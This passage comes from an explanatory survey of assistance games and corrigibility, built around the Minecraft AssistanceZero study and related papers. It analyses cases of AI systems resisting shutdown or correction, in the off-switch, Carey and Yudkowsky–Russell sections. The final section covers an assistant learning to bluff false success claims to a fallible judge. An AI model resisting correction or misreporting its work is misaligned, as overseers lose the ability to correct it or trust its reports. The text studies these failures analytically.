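The table's numbers are based on counting every break as separate evidence of equal strength. Someone who breaks a block again just after the assistant has replaced it almost certainly wants it gone, and a network with memory could learn this if it happened often enough in training. A well-trained assistant might therefore stop replacing the block sooner than the table suggests, though it would still do so because the evidence had changed its belief about the goal.

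### Why uncertainty can favour deference

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an uncertain robot has a reason to let people switch it off. In the game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, $U$. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and switches the robot off if $U$ is negative. Letting the human decide is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$, the value of the better of the other two options.

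If $U$ is +1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise, like the reward for a block, acting is worth $2q - 1$ on average and letting the human decide is worth $q$. Deferring therefore beats the better of acting and doing nothing by the smaller of $q$ and $1 - q$. This advantage is 0.4 at 60% confidence, 0.01 at 99% and zero at 100%.

People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, letting them decide is worth

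$$q(1-\varepsilon) - (1-q)\varepsilon = q - \varepsilon,$$

which beats acting only when $q < 1 - \varepsilon$. The robot defers until it is more likely to be right than the human is. With a human who is wrong 5% of the time, it stops deferring at 95% confidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring is

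$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi_H(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi_H$ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain about the action's value and the human is a good judge of it, and less reason when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

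They consider some resistance to being switched off acceptable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But they warn designers that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

In MBAG, the assistant can't announce a block and wait for approval. It has to place the block first, and the human can then remove it. Removing a wrong block earns both players +1, so the assistant has a reason to accept a justified correction. It has a reason to resist only when it thinks the human is making a mistake, as in the off-switch calculation.

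That judgement depends on the simulated human. An assistant that trains with a clumsy partner learns to discount corrections, and may then discount those of a careful person. The problem can't be removed completely, because no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely accurate, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out in its study of methods that infer goals from behaviour. Using recordings of real people should reduce the errors, but five people can't represent every way of making or correcting a mistake.

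### When the assistant's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that the off-switch argument can fail if the robot's reward function contains a bug. In its example, a hidden parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error flips the sign of the $\theta$ term, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

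The faulty robot always prefers the risky action, since it expects either 2 or 54. The bug and $\theta = 1$ occur together 5% of the time, and the human then loses 50. This lowers the expected reward by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up for. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The human knows something the robot doesn't, but the faulty robot has no reason to obey, because its uncertainty is about $\theta$ and no value of $\theta$ would make the risky action look bad to it.

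If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and then shut down the robot if it disobeys. This strategy earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. The protection fails again if the robot can avoid the state where the command is available. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified part of the system rather than on a flawless reward function and prior.

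MBAG's published reward formula contains a misprint, a sign error much like Carey's. If the program contained the same error, the assistant could predict the house perfectly and still earn reward by ruining it. The human's corrections would improve its knowledge of the goal without improving its behaviour. The trained assistants clearly don't behave like this, and anyone comparing their work with the blueprint would notice if they did. Such an error would be harder to notice in a task where nobody has written down the full goal.

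A person can also stop the Minecraft assistant by closing the program, whatever the assistant believes, because none of its actions affect the computer it runs on. Within the game, developers could add a similar safeguard by forbidding the assistant from replacing a block the human has just broken. The network already masks invalid actions, so this would take only a small change. The assistant would then always defer to the human at that location, but it could no longer repair a block broken there by accident.

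### What happens when the assistant has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that uncertainty gives a robot only a temporary reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument and includes an exchange about it with Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the off-switch and AssistanceZero papers. "Fully updated" describes a robot that has already learned everything it can about what people want.

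The post's example is an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. This is good evidence against blue paperclips. If the AI had to choose between guessing again and letting people take over, it might well let them take over. But it can also refuse to shut down, learn which remaining option is right and pursue that itself, which by its own estimate is better than deferring. If people want something that isn't on its list, the AI won't help them by learning more.

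Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. They note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

Russell replies that the example depends on a bad prior. An AI that gives some probability to every plausible goal should never become certain of a wrong one. While it can still learn more, it will act cautiously and ask permission. If its prior excludes the exact truth but includes a goal that is almost the same, people would still get nearly everything they want. He also argues that continuing to observe is an attractive alternative to shutdown only if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

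Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that point and resist shutdown before reaching it. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on goals far from human values. The crux, according to the post, is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct.

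AssistanceZero partly satisfies Russell's condition, because its goal head gives every block type a nonzero probability at every location. But a probability can be too small to matter, as the table of repeated breaks shows. A person with an unusual design might have to remove the same block many times. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test this, because they assigned players houses from the same collection that supplied the training houses.

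The study also didn't test what happens when people change their minds. The players were copying a fixed blueprint, and the assistance game assumes that the goal stays the same for the whole episode. If someone builds half a house in oak and then decides on stone, the assistant may treat the old oak blocks as evidence against the new plan until it sees enough replacements to outweigh them, even though the person would want it to go by the latest choice alone.

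MBAG can't test Yudkowsky's more serious prediction, that an AI would resist shutdown in order to act on its goal later. The assistant has no way to resist being switched off, and its discount factor gives it little reason to prepare for anything more than a minute or two away. The fact that it accepts corrections in the game is therefore weak evidence about how a more capable system with more options would behave.

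### Correcting the assistant in a single move

A robot can be hard to correct even when it is uncertain and its partner makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with its two Tetris shapes. After the first two blocks form a tower, shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one of the remaining blocks and the robot places the other.

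Someone who wants A must use the side, while someone who wants B can start with either. A robot that assumes people choose at random among equally good moves therefore expects a side placement every time for A and half the time for B. If its initial probability for A is $b$, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.3$ this is only 46%, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and puts its block on top, completing B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot completes B with a block at the side. If $b$ is below one third, the human cannot get A, however rationally they play.

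The paper's solution is a robot that assumes the human is choosing moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants B can make that obvious by building on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the human wants A. It then places its own block at the side and completes A, whatever its initial belief. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy when the human is close to perfectly rational and can signal each goal with a distinct move without any loss of reward.

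The human has to follow the same convention, though. If people who want B still choose the side half the time, this robot builds the wrong shape in half of those cases. With $b = 0.3$ it fails 35% of the time, compared with 30% for the robot that didn't look for signals. With $b = 0.1$ the figures are 45% and 10%. The paper argues that the signal-reading robot still gives people more control, because a person who learns the convention can always get the shape they want. Its evidence is proofs and calculated beliefs, and it didn't test with human players whether people would learn the convention.

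AssistanceZero is closer to the robot that doesn't look for signals, because its training partner plans without expecting help. However, the assistant's mistakes are easier to correct in MBAG than in the Tetris example, where no one can remove a block. An MBAG player can break a block that the assistant has misplaced. A person who was happy with the block would rarely break it, so breaking it is much less ambiguous than adding another block.

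The one-round solution also couldn't work for a whole MBAG house, because it needs a different human move for every possible goal and MBAG has far more possible goals than moves. It might still help with a small choice within the house, such as whether a broken block means "remove this row" or "leave a gap here", if the two players shared a convention for telling them apart.

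## What the method needs from a task, and attempts to use it elsewhere

Laidlaw and colleagues believe their approach could produce assistants for real work, such as AI pair programmers. However, MBAG is an unusually convenient task because it has a fast simulator, a collection of known goals and a reward the assistant can estimate with little computation, and a few recorded games were enough to build a passable simulated human. Most real tasks lack at least one of these, but many let the assistant ask what the person wants, which MBAG doesn't.

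### A fast simulator with known rules

Tree search has to predict an action's result without taking the action. In MBAG, the rules for moving, placing and breaking blocks fit in a small program, so the search can copy the game and try actions in the copy. Training takes about 820 million of these simulated steps. At the pace of a person playing Minecraft, roughly 0.8 seconds per step, they would take 21 years. A simulator 100 times as fast takes 76 days, or about seven hours with 256 games running in parallel, not counting the neural network's computing time.

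Without such a simulator, an assistant could learn the rules from experience, as MuZero does, but errors in the learned rules would add to errors in predicting the person. It would also need somewhere safe to collect that experience, since an assistant that books flights, for example, can't practice by buying thousands of real tickets.

A conversation is easy to copy because its state is the list of messages so far, but simulating the other person's replies is slow because it takes a language model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding whether an assistant should ask a question or act. REVOIR limits the number of language model calls by looking only one exchange ahead. In one experiment, it considers five possible questions and keeps five guesses about what the user wants.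 Simulating a reply for each combination would take 25 calls, and simulating a second exchange in the same detail would take another 625.

### A stock of known goals

AssistanceZero needs a recorded goal for every training game. In MBAG, the goals were houses that crowd workers had already built, so collecting them took almost no work. But someone who wants help writing a letter has no finished letter to record as the goal.

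Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, work out what an assistant can learn if it never sees the goal, even in training. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees a goal and takes one action. The assistant sees that action and responds, and both receive a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The goal can change from round to round, so the assistant can't simply keep guessing until the reward goes up. If both players follow the paper's algorithms, their total reward satisfies

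$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\mathrm{OPT} - \tilde{O}(T^{3/4}),$$

where OPT is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The players are therefore sure of about 63% of the best possible reward, minus a shortfall that matters less and less as the rounds go by. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

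The theorem is far from applying to MBAG. Each round has one action per player, while a house can take 1,500 steps. The algorithms' running time grows with the number of possible goals, which makes them impractical for houses. The guarantee is also uninformative until the bound on the shortfall drops below $T$, which takes 100 million rounds with ten actions per player, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case bounds, so real performance could be much better. The human must also follow an algorithm that rarely changes policy, so that the assistant can catch up. Real people won't do that, and AssistanceZero doesn't require it.

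Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, have a more practical way to do without recorded goals. A language model watches someone act and writes down several hypotheses $m_i$ about their goal, with probabilities $q_i$. It then receives the reward

$$\sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i.$$

The first sum is larger when the model puts more probability on goals that are plausible to begin with and would explain the person's actions. The second is larger when the model spreads probability across several goals. Suppose there are two possible goals, and the product in square brackets is 0.08 for one and 0.02 for the other. The reward is highest, at ln 0.10 or −2.30, when the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, as Bayes' rule would. Putting all the probability on the first goal gives a reward of ln 0.08, or −2.53.

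Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need labelled goals, but it does need an estimate of how likely a person's actions would be under each possible goal. They use a planner to make this estimate in a grid world and a language model in a simulated household. Their method therefore relies more on a model of human behaviour than one that requires known goals.

Twelve people took part in a test of the household version, each completing four tasks while a helper agent tried to work out what they were doing and fetch things for them. The same agent ran on three different goal-inference models.

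| Model that infers the goal | Speedup over working alone |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.7% (standard error 6.3) |
| Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial model without this training | 23.4% (standard error 6.4) |

The training clearly made the small model more useful. The gap between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), though 12 people are too few to show that the two are equally good. In tests with simulated people, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the model could keep only one hypothesis, and to 5.2% without the second sum in the reward. That fits the argument for acting on a belief instead of a single best guess.

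MindZero only infers goals, and an existing planner decides how to help. It could replace AssistanceZero's goal head, but it doesn't learn when to wait or act.

### A reward that is cheap to compute from beliefs

The edit distance in MBAG is a sum over locations, so ten probabilities per location are enough to score any block. Conversations and computer programs are harder to score part by part. Suppose each line of a 20-line program has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole program works 36% of the time. If the lines are all right or all wrong together, because they depend on the same reading of the user's request, it works 95% of the time. The probabilities for single lines are the same in both cases, so an assistant can't use them alone to decide whether the program is ready to hand over. Programs also have no fixed list of lines to predict, since two very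 different programs can do the same job.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a set of test cases as the goal for a coding assistant. If each passed test earned one point, the reward would again be a sum. But the assistant would need to guess which of an unlimited number of possible tests are in the set, and predict whether its code would pass each one.

REVOIR goes back to complete guesses, like the particles in POMCP. One prompt has a language model write a few possible intents $\theta_n$ in plain English. Another gives each intent a weight $w_n$ for how well it fits the conversation, and a third scores a proposed action $a$ against each intent. With the weights scaled to add up to one, the expected reward is

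$$\bar{G}(a) = \sum_n w_n\, \hat{G}(a, \theta_n).$$

The language model can write new intents after every message, so the guesses don't run out as a list of sampled houses would. But scoring one action takes a separate judgement for every intent, while AssistanceZero needs only some arithmetic on ten numbers. And if the true intent is never listed, the average can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

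In some tasks outside Minecraft, the reward is also a sum over parts. ADAPT, one of the two benchmarks that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use, simulates cooking for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of preferences the assistant satisfies. REVOIR did best on ADAPT when it split its belief into components and updated each one independently, much as the goal head treats locations. AssistanceZero's kind of belief may therefore suit tasks where the goal is a list of separate requirements, even if it doesn't suit essay writing.

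### A simulated human who behaves like a person

MBAG's simulated human was trained on data from five people and used search (piKL) to build at a human pace. Much more human data is available for simulating users of language models, but developers often prompt a model to play the user instead of training one on that data.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this shortcut hurts performance. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. Three simulators were role-playing models of increasing realism. The fourth was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations. The table shows how the resulting assistants did on WildBench (a test built from held-out WildChat conversations),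 with two of the simulators, and with real people.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench checklist items met (%) | Score with basic role-player (0–100) | Score with fine-tuned simulator (0–100) | Win rate with real people against the original assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1 | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6 | 87.6 | 78.2 | Not tested |
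| Role-player with personas | 57.7 | 87.6 | 80.3 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5 | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1 |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points but made no detectable difference for real people. Similarly, in MBAG, the assistant trained with the AlphaZero human model learned to help that model but barely helped other partners. A developer who tests an assistant only with its training partner would miss this problem.

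Suh and colleagues tried role-playing models of up to 32 billion parameters and found no significant gain from the larger size. Their explanation is that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a user. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters did help, raising the checklist score from 60.7% to 64.8%.

The human results come from 283 people working on blog posts, creative writing and personal statements, so they may not carry over to other tasks. On WildBench, the choice between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator made no significant difference to maths or coding, where success depends mostly on getting the right answer.

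Simulated users can also get their own goals wrong. In *AutoForge*, a system for training agents in automatically generated environments, a language model compares the simulated user's statements with its assigned goal, and training masks out the user's errors (full prompt in *AutoForge* (2025)). This makes sense when a simulated customer invents an order number, because the assistant shouldn't lose reward for accepting it. But real customers misread order numbers too, and if the filter removes every such mistake, the assistant gets no practice at catching them.

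### A way to ask questions

An MBAG assistant can't ask the human a question such as "oak or stone?". The people in the recorded games couldn't talk to their assistant either, so the simulated human never learned to answer. In principle, the search could treat a question like any other action if the human-action head could predict the reply. Each node would then need branches for possible answers as well as possible blocks.

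REVOIR makes this comparison directly. It estimates the value of acting now and the value of asking first, and picks the larger:

$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}\text{ after the answer}\big] - \text{cost of the question and answer}.$$

It estimates the expectation by sampling an intent from its belief and having a language model answer the question as a user with that intent. It then updates the belief using the answer and scores the best action it can find after the update.

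Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the right response is worth 1. Acting immediately is worth 0.6. A question that settles which reading is right raises this to 1, so asking is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.4. If the user can correct a wrong response with a penalty of $c$, acting is worth $0.6 + 0.4(1 - c) = 1 - 0.4c$, because a correction is needed only 40% of the time. Asking with the same penalty is worth $1 - c$, so acting first is now better and REVOIR should ask less.

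A common alternative, choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, doesn't account for this. It can also favour a question that distinguishes between two interpretations of what the user wants, even when the assistant should give the same answer under both. The user's reply would then reveal a lot about the user without helping the assistant decide what to do.

On ADAPT, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences for new types of user and 58.8% for types that appeared among its examples. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR beat a baseline that always asks by about six percentage points. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, when the assistant's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR was about as accurate as the uncertainty-reducing methods. One of those methods was slightly more accurate, but they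 asked up to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer clarifications in total, while every other method in that comparison needed more. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think didn't produce the same behaviour, as GPT-5.4-mini asked very little at higher effort settings.

All the users in these tests were simulated. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic scoring in 41 of 57, so some of the smaller differences could be due to the grading. REVOIR also can't plan a series of questions, and on ADAPT it has to ask all its questions before it starts cooking.

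### BlockAssist

MBAG's simulated human was based on recordings of only five players. BlockAssist (2025), Gensyn's demonstration of the AssistanceZero set-up, could in principle have addressed this weakness by recording many more. Each user started with an assistant that had learned little more than the game's commands. The software uploaded the retrained models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a public leaderboard tracked users' progress.

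Gensyn claims that this kind of learning scales better than RLHF because nobody has to label anything, and that recorded actions are more informative than manual labels. It also tells users that every block they place makes the assistant smarter. The announcement gives no evidence for these claims, not even a comparison of one assistant before and after training.

The uploaded models don't settle the matter. One model's Hugging Face page, *Gensyn BlockAssist*, describes the project as a "distributed extension" of AssistanceZero and gives no test results. The file listing for another upload there refers to MBAG's behaviour-cloning code, and a third upload, from the user Sokolova, has its policy in a folder called "policies/human". File names are weak evidence, but these suggest that at least some users' recordings were used to train a model that imitates the player. Training such a model is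 only the first step in Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Someone would still have to train an assistant with the new human model and check whether that assistant helps more than the old one.

### A plan for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper by proposing to replace RLHF in the training of language models. In their proposal, each message is an action, and the human and the assistant take turns until the human ends the conversation. The human's goal is a written task description that the assistant never sees. A second language model plays the human, with the description in its prompt and possibly extra training on real chats. A third reads the finished conversation and judges whether the assistant completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, and running them would replace the judge.

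They expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions when a task is too complicated to explain in a message or two, because its reward depends on the whole conversation. RLHF usually rewards one response at a time, which encourages the assistant to guess what the user wants.

The training in Suh and colleagues' study comes closest to this. Their simulated user has an intent that the assistant can't see, and the two converse for up to five exchanges. Two judge models that are given the intent rate the quality of the responses from 0 to 10 instead of deciding whether a task is complete. The assistant learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no tree search and no separate prediction of the goal. REVOIR has an explicit belief and looks ahead, but it doesn't train the assistant. No published work appears to combine the two approaches by training a language model with AssistanceZero.

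PPO's poor results in MBAG may not carry over to language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge about what people want and how to respond, whereas the PPO assistant began with random weights. The gains in Suh and colleagues' study show that plain reinforcement learning, without search, can improve a language model.

### Would it reduce deception?

The proposal's main attraction is that fooling the user doesn't raise the reward, whereas fooling a rater does in RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues claim the same advantage for assistance games in general. In this proposal, it comes from the judge having the task description and making its own decision.

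But the judge can also be fooled. Suppose the assistant can't do a task, and completing it is worth 1. If the judge accepts a false claim of success 10% of the time, bluffing earns 0.1 on average and admitting failure earns 0, so training still favours bluffing. The incentive is a fifth of what it would be with a rater who is fooled half the time. A penalty for false claims that the judge catches would reverse the incentive, but the proposal doesn't include one. In this example, any penalty above about 0.11 would be enough, since $0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.11$ is roughly zero.

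The 10% probably wouldn't stay at 10% either, because training would favor the claims that the judge misses. A related problem is that an assistant can overfit to the biases of the judge that trains it, so Suh and colleagues used different judge models for training and for WildBench. Laidlaw and colleagues specify a judge as capable as the assistant, which should help with faulty reasoning, but it helps less with a claim like "I checked this against the original source" if the judge sees only the conversation.

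Hidden tests are a stronger safeguard, because their results depend on running the code and not on what the assistant says about it. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses a similar check for travel planning, but to evaluate assistants rather than train them. A simulated traveller has eight preferences, and the assistant searches catalogues that the traveller can't see. A program then compares the assistant's recorded choices with a private answer key, so persuading the traveller that a hotel is perfect earns nothing unless the assistant also records the right choice. Both methods work only where someone can write the tests or the answer key, and neither penalizes a harm that nobody thought to check for.

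The need to save computing time favors the opposite approach. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) train simulated users to rate each response from 1 to 5 before replying, then use the ratings as the assistant's reward. They report that this works about as well as an external judge and cuts the computation per training run by more than half. But they deliberately limit the simulated user's reasoning to things a real user could notice, so an assistant that hides a bug well enough still gets a high rating. RLHF has the same weakness, and the proposal was meant to fix it.

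A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on the simulated user's ratings and one on an informed judge's verdicts, and give both some tasks they can't complete. Comparing how often each one falsely claimed success would show how much the judge helps. Suh and colleagues' human study doesn't measure this, because its participants chose the response they preferred, and people can prefer a convincing falsehood.
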